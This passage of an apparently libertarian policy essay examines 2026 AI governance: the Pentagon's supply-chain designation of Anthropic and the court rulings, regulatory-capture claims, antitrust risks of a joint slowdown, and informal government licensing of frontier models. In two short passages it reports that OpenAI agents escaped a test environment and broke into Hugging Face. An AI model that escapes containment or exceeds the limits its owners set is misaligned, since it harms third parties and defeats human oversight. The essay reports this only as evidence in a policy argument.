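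On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to force it to comply. Lin noted that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

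Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations in March were narrower and applied to work for the Pentagon. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the official notice, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

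The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company in California. She found that the government had illegally punished it for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misapplied a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

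On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

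The two courts were interpreting different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the one before her. They disagreed more directly about free speech. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. The appeals court is probably right about the cause, since Hegseth would presumably have left the company alone if it had signed. But wanting reliable military software does not explain why Trump also banned Claude from agencies such as the housing finance regulator.

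On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

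### What the liberty groups said

Groups that disagree about most AI laws supported Anthropic. Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball and the certification group Fathom, among others. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, argued that the designation threatened the free market, according to the law firm BCLP. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned against forcing AI companies to take part in mass domestic surveillance. The opening pages of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) name only one outside supporter of the government, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

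Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who was dismissive of warnings of doom, said in *Cato Expert Warns of First Amendment Stakes in Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that the case was about "far more than just a standard procurement dispute." By joining the FIRE brief, Cato also endorsed Amodei's view that AI-driven mass surveillance poses "serious, novel risks to our fundamental liberties" and that the law has not caught up. This is among the closest that a libertarian institute has come to the views of AI safety advocates.

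FIRE and its partners made two legal arguments. They argued first that officials had openly punished Anthropic for its opinions. Hegseth had attacked the company's "ideological whims" and promised to find a "more patriotic" service. They also argued that training a model is a form of expression. On this view, Anthropic's choices about what Claude will say resemble a newspaper's choices about what to print, so the government may not order the company to remove its safeguards. Reason (2026) called Anthropic's free-speech claim "interesting—and controversial".

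Safety advocates should be careful with the comparison to a newspaper. If the First Amendment stops the government from making a developer remove safeguards, it may also stop the government from making one add them. The brief itself cites a scholar who thinks that requiring developers to train models on particular principles could count as compelled speech. The retaliation argument doesn't have this problem, because it bars the government from punishing critics but leaves open what rules the government may apply to everyone.

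### The national-security reply

Defenders of the Pentagon say that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, and that Congress and the courts should decide what is lawful. They argue that a company that adds its own restrictions puts its judgement in place of theirs. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he does not think a supplier the military depends on should keep control over lawful uses. Classical liberals may well agree where national defence is concerned.

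The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials phone the company if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but a commander could still wonder how it would respond next time. Testing the current model offers limited reassurance. At the May hearing, Katsas remarked that the AI of three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

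These are good reasons to use another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but much weaker reasons to declare the company a security risk. Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The technology trade group CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk.

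The reply is even weaker on surveillance. A promise to stay within the law does little to reassure someone who thinks the law allows too much. Intelligence agencies can answer that a model may protect privacy, because it can search a million messages and show an officer only the two that mention a bomb. That is an advantage if the agency searches only for bombs. But the same system could search for tax protesters the next day at almost no extra cost, so the public needs a rule about what officials may search for and a way to check that they obey it.

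### From limits on officials to limits on developers

The dispute showed that a company's own terms can do little to protect the public. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Only Congress or the courts could set a limit that binds the government whichever model it uses.

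Such a law could require a warrant before an agency buys Americans' personal data or searches foreign-intelligence collections for it. It could treat AI analysis of a person's combined records as a search, even when the government obtained each record legally. Procurement rules could require human approval for lethal force, as well as logs of what officials ask their models to do, for judges and inspectors to examine. They could also let a supplier refuse a use without being blacklisted. A strict libertarian can support all of this, because it restrains the people who use force.

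Limits on government use of AI do not restrict what companies may build. A libertarian would have to accept several further claims before fear of the state could justify a rule against training certain models. One is that the government will get hold of any powerful model, whether by purchase, pressure or compulsion. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes this fairly easy to believe. Another is that legal limits on officials will fail. They have often failed in secret programmes, although *Carpenter* shows that courts sometimes strengthen them.

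The rule would also have to keep dangerous abilities away from governments without banning most of what makes AI useful. This is much harder, because a model that can search a nation's messages for dissent can also translate letters and filter spam. American limits would not stop a foreign government from building its own system. Officials with the power to forbid models might also keep the best ones for themselves, and Hyperdimensional calls a state monopoly on advanced AI "the ultimate dystopia to avoid".

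Finally, the developer would have to be responsible for what officials do with its product. Robert Nozick distinguished dangerous acts from acts that merely help a later wrongdoer, which counts against holding the developer responsible, since an official must still choose to abuse the model. The case for responsibility is stronger when a company builds a system specifically to identify a government's critics. A libertarian could treat that company as an accomplice without accepting any limit on general-purpose models.

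## Whether AI safety rules protect large companies from competition

Limits on officials have little effect on competition between AI companies, but rules for developers can change it. Many free-market critics suspect that the largest developers want rules for that reason. If the critics are right, a libertarian who supports a safety law is helping a big company use the state against its rivals.

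### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies can shape a rule in their favour before any regulator exists to enforce it. The R Street Institute summarises the economist George Stigler's explanation that small, organised groups lobby the legislators who oversee their industry. Suppose a rule is worth $300 million a year to one company and costs each American 90 cents. The company will hire lobbyists, but almost nobody else will write to a legislator over 90 cents.

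In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), added an explanation of why such rules often have respectable supporters. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought Sunday sales were wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the laws because their legal competitors had to close that day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could offer them money. The two groups did not have to meet, and the Baptists could be sincere.

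Critics soon applied this to AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI projects above a certain level of capability. OpenAI then had the best-known AI product on the market. The next month Marc Andreessen published an essay that cast people who feared AI as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from barriers to entry as the bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

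The charge returned in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company and that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress. He said some of this coordination would need government support. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies lobby for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

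In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the columnist Erick Erickson argues that AI safety rules protect large companies from competition. He discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the piece. His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. He also notes that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund many of the groups that want AI regulated. Their funding is a good reason to ask who pays an evaluator, but it is weaker evidence that the fear of AI is a business strategy, since both men were paying for AI safety work years before Anthropic existed.

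People who use Yandle's story tend to forget that a company's profit from a safety rule does not show that its models are safe, just as a bootlegger's profit does not show whether Sunday drinking does harm. The roles can also be reversed, as when investors who would lose money under a safety law welcome the support of libertarian scholars who sincerely oppose it on principle.

### How a fixed cost favours large companies

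According to the Patriot Post column, safety rules can protect large companies from competition because an audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose that a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year in audits, lawyers and extra staff. The table compares a law that covers everyone with one that exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Cost as a share of revenue with a $500 million threshold |
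|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $200 million | 5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the threshold, the smallest company pays 2,500 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest does. The smallest would probably close, and the largest might consider $10 million a low price for removing a competitor. With the threshold, the smallest company pays nothing, so the law slightly favours it over the largest.

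A threshold also creates a smaller problem. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in sales but takes on $10 million in compliance costs. It could hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger company that already pays for audits, which would reduce competition. Lighter duties for companies just above the threshold would help.

The revenue threshold can also exempt a company whose model is dangerous. The danger depends on what the model can do, and a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors may train a very capable one before it has any sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised about $3 billion without releasing a product. SB 53's heaviest duties would not apply to a laboratory without sales. Legislators could instead base the threshold on spending on computing power. That would match the danger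 more closely, but it would also subject some challengers to the rules sooner.

For a company competing at the frontier, paperwork is a minor barrier. If training a model costs $1 billion, $10 million in safety costs adds 1%. Amodei argued in an August 2026 reply to an investor on X that AI tends to concentrate power regardless of regulation, because better models need more computing power. He is right that the need for computing power matters more than the cost of an audit.

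Waiting for permission could matter much more. Suppose a licensing agency takes six months to approve a model. An established company keeps selling its previous model in the meantime, while a new company that spends $50 million a month and has nothing to sell loses $300 million. The agency could also refuse the new company, as the aviation board refused new airlines. Fear of capture is therefore a strong objection to licensing but a fairly weak one to a disclosure law with a high threshold, although critics often use it against both.

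### Using the fear of capture to choose rules

Someone who expects companies to bend the rules can prefer rules that are harder to bend. Lobbyists have less room to influence a short rule with a published threshold than a duty to be "responsible", whose meaning officials and companies will settle in private. If the rule binds only the largest developers, they cannot use it to burden smaller ones. Limiting officials' discretion also leaves them few favours to offer companies.

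Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI Office works with companies, campaigners and scientists on codes for general-purpose models. Reason magazine complains that "bootleggers and Baptists now sit together in the open". It also criticizes traditional regulation, but argues that fixed guardrails would at least let companies compete within them instead of negotiating with regulators and one another.

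The same suspicion applies when a company asks for less law. Immunity from lawsuits is worth most to the companies with the most to lose in court, so a public choice theorist should have been as wary of the Illinois liability bill that OpenAI backed as of any licence. Preemption is less clear-cut, because one national rule could help small companies. If each of 50 states required a separate $1 million filing, the total would ruin many startups but barely affect a large company. But that argument is much weaker when the state laws already exempt small companies. Preemption then mainly benefits large ones, particularly if Congress overrides the state laws and puts nothing in their place.

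Amodei says Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. He cites the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, and says the company objected that the threshold in SB 1047 was too low. He also wants more rigorous tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He thinks people who equate regulation with capture overlook that fair procedures can spread power, just as courts protect weak people better than a mob would. A libertarian might reply that courts do this because they apply known rules to everyone, which is an argument for some kinds of regulation and against others.

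If a simple rule later becomes more burdensome, the companies it first covered will already have experienced lobbyists, as well as former employees working at the agency. A law that needs no new agency, or that expires unless legislators renew it, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Who lobbied for what

From 2024 to early 2026, most large developers opposed the main safety bills, asked for high thresholds and paid for the campaigns of politicians who oppose regulation. If they had wanted safety rules as protection from competitors, they should have done the opposite.

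| Proposal | Main companies and investors in favour | Main companies and investors against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Elon Musk, owner of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, and trade groups for technology companies |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, through lobbyists; Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |

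Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups, so their opposition to SB 1047 fits the fear that the bill would hurt small companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, which is harder to explain, because a bill that hurt smaller competitors should have protected them. Altman had also changed his mind about licensing by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", even though OpenAI had far more customers to protect by then than when he first proposed a licence. In Europe, as *reverse regulatory capture* points out, OpenAI had lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high risk" category, which would have brought strict legal duties.

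The late amendments to SB 53 also did the opposite of what a company seeking protection from competition would want. They raised the revenue threshold and removed the audits, which were the largest fixed cost.

Election money followed the same pattern. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state AI laws and wants one national framework, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put another $65 million into its own committees. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. At that early stage of the campaign, the industry-friendly committees had raised more than nine times as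 much as Anthropic had given to the other side. Donations are better evidence of what companies want than speeches, because a company that secretly wanted regulation would have little reason to spend millions trying to prevent it.

This record refutes the claim that big AI companies as a group pushed for safety laws to shut out small ones, but it is weaker evidence against the same claim about Anthropic alone. A single company can gain from a rule that costs its rivals more than itself, and Anthropic already did much of what SB 53 requires. Anthropic also markets itself as careful about safety, so a law that makes customers think about safety may help it. None of this shows that its concern is insincere, and it did argue for exemptions that help its challengers.

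Capture can also mean that companies prevent or weaken regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules with the wrong priorities. The White House agreement of September 2026 is a possible example. Technology executives met with the president, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Public choice theory gives no reason to trust a private bargain between officials and large companies more than a statute.

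The pattern has shifted since the summer of 2026. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, and Altman committed the company to embedded evaluators within a day of Amodei's essay. A critic can say that the leading companies now have a lead to protect, but OpenAI also had a reason to worry and a reputation to repair after its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its public position fits all of these motives, so the companies' specific requests are better evidence. The most suspicious is the request for permission to cooperate.

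### Whether a joint slowdown is a cartel

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", as Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they wanted help because no company can risk slowing down alone, even if all of them would be better off slowing down together.

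An agreement would solve this problem, but competitors who agree to produce less are usually called a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms, but condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that an agreement to restrict output is a standard example of a per se violation, and that a promise not to develop or release a model looks very much like an agreement to restrict output.

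Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers. But a company that wrongly counts on this faces years of lawsuits and damages of three times the loss.

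The legal risk depends on how the scheme is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, Felstead considers the scheme more defensible than a direct agreement between the companies, but still risky. Companies are most likely to keep to a formal agreement with inspections and penalties, but its written terms would also be the best evidence against them.

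Sacks dismissed the legal worry. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down if they want to, to stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel", and to leave product liability in place. Days later, on 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The suit may well fail, because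 executives can praise one another's essays without agreeing to anything, but it shows that the companies had reason to worry.

The companies nevertheless asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of big business agreed. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law can already accommodate safety cooperation or whether the agencies should publish clearer guidance. Guidance would be narrower than an exemption, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

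A cartel normally restricts output to raise its members' profits, and a slowdown could have the same effect. According to The Patriot Post column, OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026. If the leading companies all cut their spending on new models together, each could save billions without losing customers to the others, which is a real reason for suspicion. But a cartel can be useful when its product harms third parties. The economist Robert Solow observed in 1974 that the monopolist is the conservationist's friend, because he sells less of a natural resource and so uses it up more slowly. Still, companies that set the length of their own slowdown will choose the profitable length, which may be shorter or longer than safety requires.

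The strict libertarian Murray Rothbard opposed antitrust laws because a company that agrees to produce less has used no force against anyone. He expected cartels to collapse as members cheated and new competitors arrived, unless the government enforced them. On his principles, AI companies should be free to sign a pact without a waiver, and the subscribers who sued are the ones calling on the state to use force. He would object only if Congress made the pact compulsory. Yet Felstead calls a statute the "cleanest solution" to the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order to stop are not conspiring.

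Companies outside the pact make the choice harder. According to the column, Meta's open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders went at half speed and Meta did not, Meta would catch up in eight months. A cartel would not want that, and Amodei cites this effect as proof of good faith, since Anthropic's preferred version would not restrain companies that are catching up. But it would also be bad for safety, because the dangerous model would arrive a few months later from another company. To prevent that, the limit has to apply to every company that reaches the frontier, which would also stop challengers from overtaking the leaders.

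By November the proposal had moved towards legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause but wants a law that includes limits on recursive self-improvement and on the pace of frontier AI development. A free-market reader who accepts the danger could support such a law if it set a measurable trigger, applied it equally to the leaders and expired after a fixed time. Even then, a challenger that reached the limit would have to slow down, while the leaders kept the customers they had won before the law.

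## Whether AI safety rules restrain the state or strengthen it

A law that limited the pace of AI development would need officials to enforce it, and many libertarians fear those officials more than they fear the companies. Libertarians who take AI seriously disagree most deeply about whether safety rules would restrain the state or strengthen it. Some want to define what the state may do before it takes more power. Others expect the next government that wants to control AI to use any such definition to do so.

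### Ball's case for defining the state's role first

In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in May 2026, Dean Ball gives four reasons for accepting rules on catastrophic misuse, though he opposes almost every other AI regulation. The first is that mass death and destruction are bad. The second is that national defence is one of the main reasons for having a state, so a danger on that scale is the state's business. The third is the economic argument about companies that could never pay for the damage. The fourth, which he thinks may be the most important, is a prediction that once a model can serve as a weapon, the security agencies will try to keep it for themselves and whomever they consider worthy. He thinks this would give the government an unprecedented means of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the technology's benefits.

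If Ball is right, libertarians cannot keep the state out. He argues that denying the danger "at best, buys you a little time before Leviathan wakes" (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state). Ball wants sceptics of state power to "own the issue" by proposing a narrow role for the state while they can still influence its limits. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that do some good for safety and give governments "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control". Ball himself proposes a layer of private certifiers between the agencies and the developers.

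His proposals cover only misuse because he doubts that AI will kill everyone. He argues that researchers have made more progress on alignment than many of them expected a decade ago, and he thinks the practical returns to intelligence are very high but limited. He also applies Hayek's point about scattered knowledge to AI. A chip company that uses AI agents in its factory will insist that they never share its data with rivals, so no single system will know everything. His one exception is biology, where he thinks an AI might design a weapon that could wipe out humanity.

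The argument from scattered knowledge assumes that AI systems stay within the limits their owners set. OpenAI's agents exceeded those limits when they escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face two months later. The attack came nowhere near causing extinction, but it makes the argument less reassuring. Readers who consider loss of control more likely than Ball does will think his rules cover too little.

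### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, thinks safety advocates have been naive about who will enforce their rules. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published in March during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Patel (2026) compares a law built on terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk" to "handing a power hungry leader a fully loaded bazooka". Under such a law, he argues, a government could call a model manipulative for criticising its tariffs, or treat a model that refuses to help with mass surveillance as a threat to national security.

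Officials have stretched the meaning of plainer words than these. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the National Security Agency (NSA) relied on that word to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. A secret court approved the programme for years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

Better drafting can make a rule harder to misuse. An official would struggle to apply the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries to a chatbot's opinion of tariffs. But if a rule is to act before a disaster, someone has to judge whether a model could cause harm on that scale.

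Patel would instead ban specific destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuse of AI. He points out that free societies restricted the weapons of the industrial age without giving the state control of every factory. This fits libertarian principles well, but cyberattacks are already illegal, and a ban does little to stop an attacker whom the police cannot reach or a model that acts without orders. Patel admits that companies may need rules to stop them undercutting one another on safety, that some regulation is probably inevitable, and that he does not know how to design it safely. He also says that if only one organisation could build the most dangerous systems, it should not be a private company. He and Ball share much of the same fear of the state, and differ mainly over whether a carefully written law can restrain the state.

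An older objection is that even honest officials may make AI more dangerous by directing attention to the wrong problem. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with an invented story. Alice, who works on a company's safety team, worries about what a new model can do. Her manager orders her to work only on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator will not approve the model until she fixes that problem. Congress wrote the rules before anyone knew about the danger that worries her.

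Although the story proves nothing by itself, it describes a real burden. If a company has 100 safety researchers and complying with a rule occupies 30 of them, the rule has to do more good than those 30 would have done without it. This objection is strong against detailed technical standards but much weaker against liability, which lets the company decide what its researchers should study.

### How a voluntary system became compulsory

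Ball's prediction was already plausible in May. President Trump set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints, but by early that month his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic had alarmed officials with Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from public release.

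The order that Trump signed on 2 June looked close to Cowen's formula. According to the text in the Federal Register, the director of the NSA would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and to help it choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. The order also stated that it created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", a disclaimer that Lawfare traces to a fight over whether the voluntary system would stay voluntary. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics was pleased that the order required no "federal permission slip", but warned in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that the order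 could still become a gatekeeping system that favoured established companies.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

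Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account should be read with some caution. Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump White House, might have been expected to defend the decision. In Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said there were real security concerns behind it, but also political motives, and that the official explanation kept changing.

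The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the kind of elastic word Patel had warned about when he announced that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

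OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. It had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model to only about 20 partners, and the government approved each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

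Writing in Lawfare in October, Conner called the result a de facto licensing system. He had argued in August, for the Center for American Progress, that the steps together created a licence, though no single step did. Officials now decided what standard a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could use it. The administration had reportedly finished its framework by then but would not publish it. The watchdog group Protect Democracy went to court for information about it, as the group's Joe Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

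### What each side can claim from 2026

Ball can fairly say that the absence of an AI statute protected nobody. An administration that disliked regulation used powers it already had to take control of two releases within a month. Even Adam Thierer, who opposes most new AI laws, said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's first priority seemed to be "taking down Anthropic", and he worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". Transformer, a publication about AI, called the outcome the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after customers had begun to rely on the model.

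Patel can reply that the same officials would have run any new licensing agency. They stretched an export law to stop Americans from using an American product, and a law written for AI would have given them a firmer legal basis. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute, so the lack of a statute limits the president. But courts can enforce that limit only if somebody sues. Anthropic complied at once and negotiated, and OpenAI had little to challenge because it had agreed to a request.

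The summer's events also count against Cowen's formula. US officials recalled Fable even though the government had helped test its safeguards in the weeks before launch and the June order had just promised them a regular process for seeing new models. Cowen's defenders can point out that the process was not due for 60 days, so the government did not yet have the control the formula recommends. Still, public choice theory gives little reason to expect an agency with some control to stop wanting more.

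Whether a statute would restrain the state depends on whether it also limits the powers the state already has. Suppose Congress let officials suspend a dangerous model for 45 days, subject to court review, but left existing export controls unchanged. Officials who wanted to avoid court review would use the export controls instead. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto to apply no matter which law the government uses.

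The historical evidence for Ball's strategy is mixed. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court stopped him, and Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. In 1978 Congress allowed wiretapping inside the country only under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws. After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA bypassed the Act on the president's orders. Newspapers exposed this in 2005, and Congress legalised much of it in 2008.

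A legal limit is therefore worth much more when outsiders can find out that officials have broken it. This is a serious problem for the present system because the government keeps both its test and its framework secret. Ball himself worries that intelligence agencies will one day test models the public has never heard of against standards nobody is allowed to disclose.

### Which measures libertarian commitments rule out

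A strict libertarian such as Murray Rothbard would reject every measure in the table below, because each lets the state act against people who have not harmed or attacked anyone.

| Measure | Power it gives the state | Main commitment it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing before release | To inspect a private model and delay its sale | People may use their property without first proving it safe |
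| Licensing | To refuse a release | People may trade without official permission |
| Tracking of chips | To know who has large amounts of computing power, and where | The state may not watch people it has no reason to suspect |
| Limits on open-weight models | To forbid publication | Free speech |
| Treaty-backed halt | To stop a whole field of research in every country | Peaceful work is free, and people may leave a country whose laws they reject |

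Classical liberals can allow exceptions for national defence and for emergencies, but both are easy to abuse. The June directive cited national security, and Anthropic received no details. An exception restrains officials only if they must show a judge what the threat is. Expiry dates help less than they seem to. The main law behind American export controls lapsed in August 2001, but presidents kept the controls in force until 2018 by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year.

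**Testing before release** is the easiest of these measures to make acceptable. The James Madison Institute opposes compulsory vetting but welcomes voluntary tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to which Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models since 2024. A compulsory test would be less open to abuse if the developer could release the model after 30 days unless a court ordered otherwise, because officials could then no longer block a model by doing nothing.

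National defence is a good reason to involve the NSA, which knows a great deal about hacking, and to keep the test questions secret from attackers. It is a weaker reason to keep the pass mark secret. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own use for a model that finds software flaws. A separate civilian tester would reduce that conflict of interest.

**Licensing** is harder to accept because the developer has to wait for permission. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit favouritism, but a small company could run out of money before it won its appeal. A court order against a particular model would interfere much less. The developer could release its model unless the government proved that it was too dangerous, and a libertarian who accepts force against an imminent threat could support that. Anthropic's statement accepted that the government should be able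 to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That leaves open whether the developer or the government has to prove its case, which matters more to a libertarian than any other part of the process.

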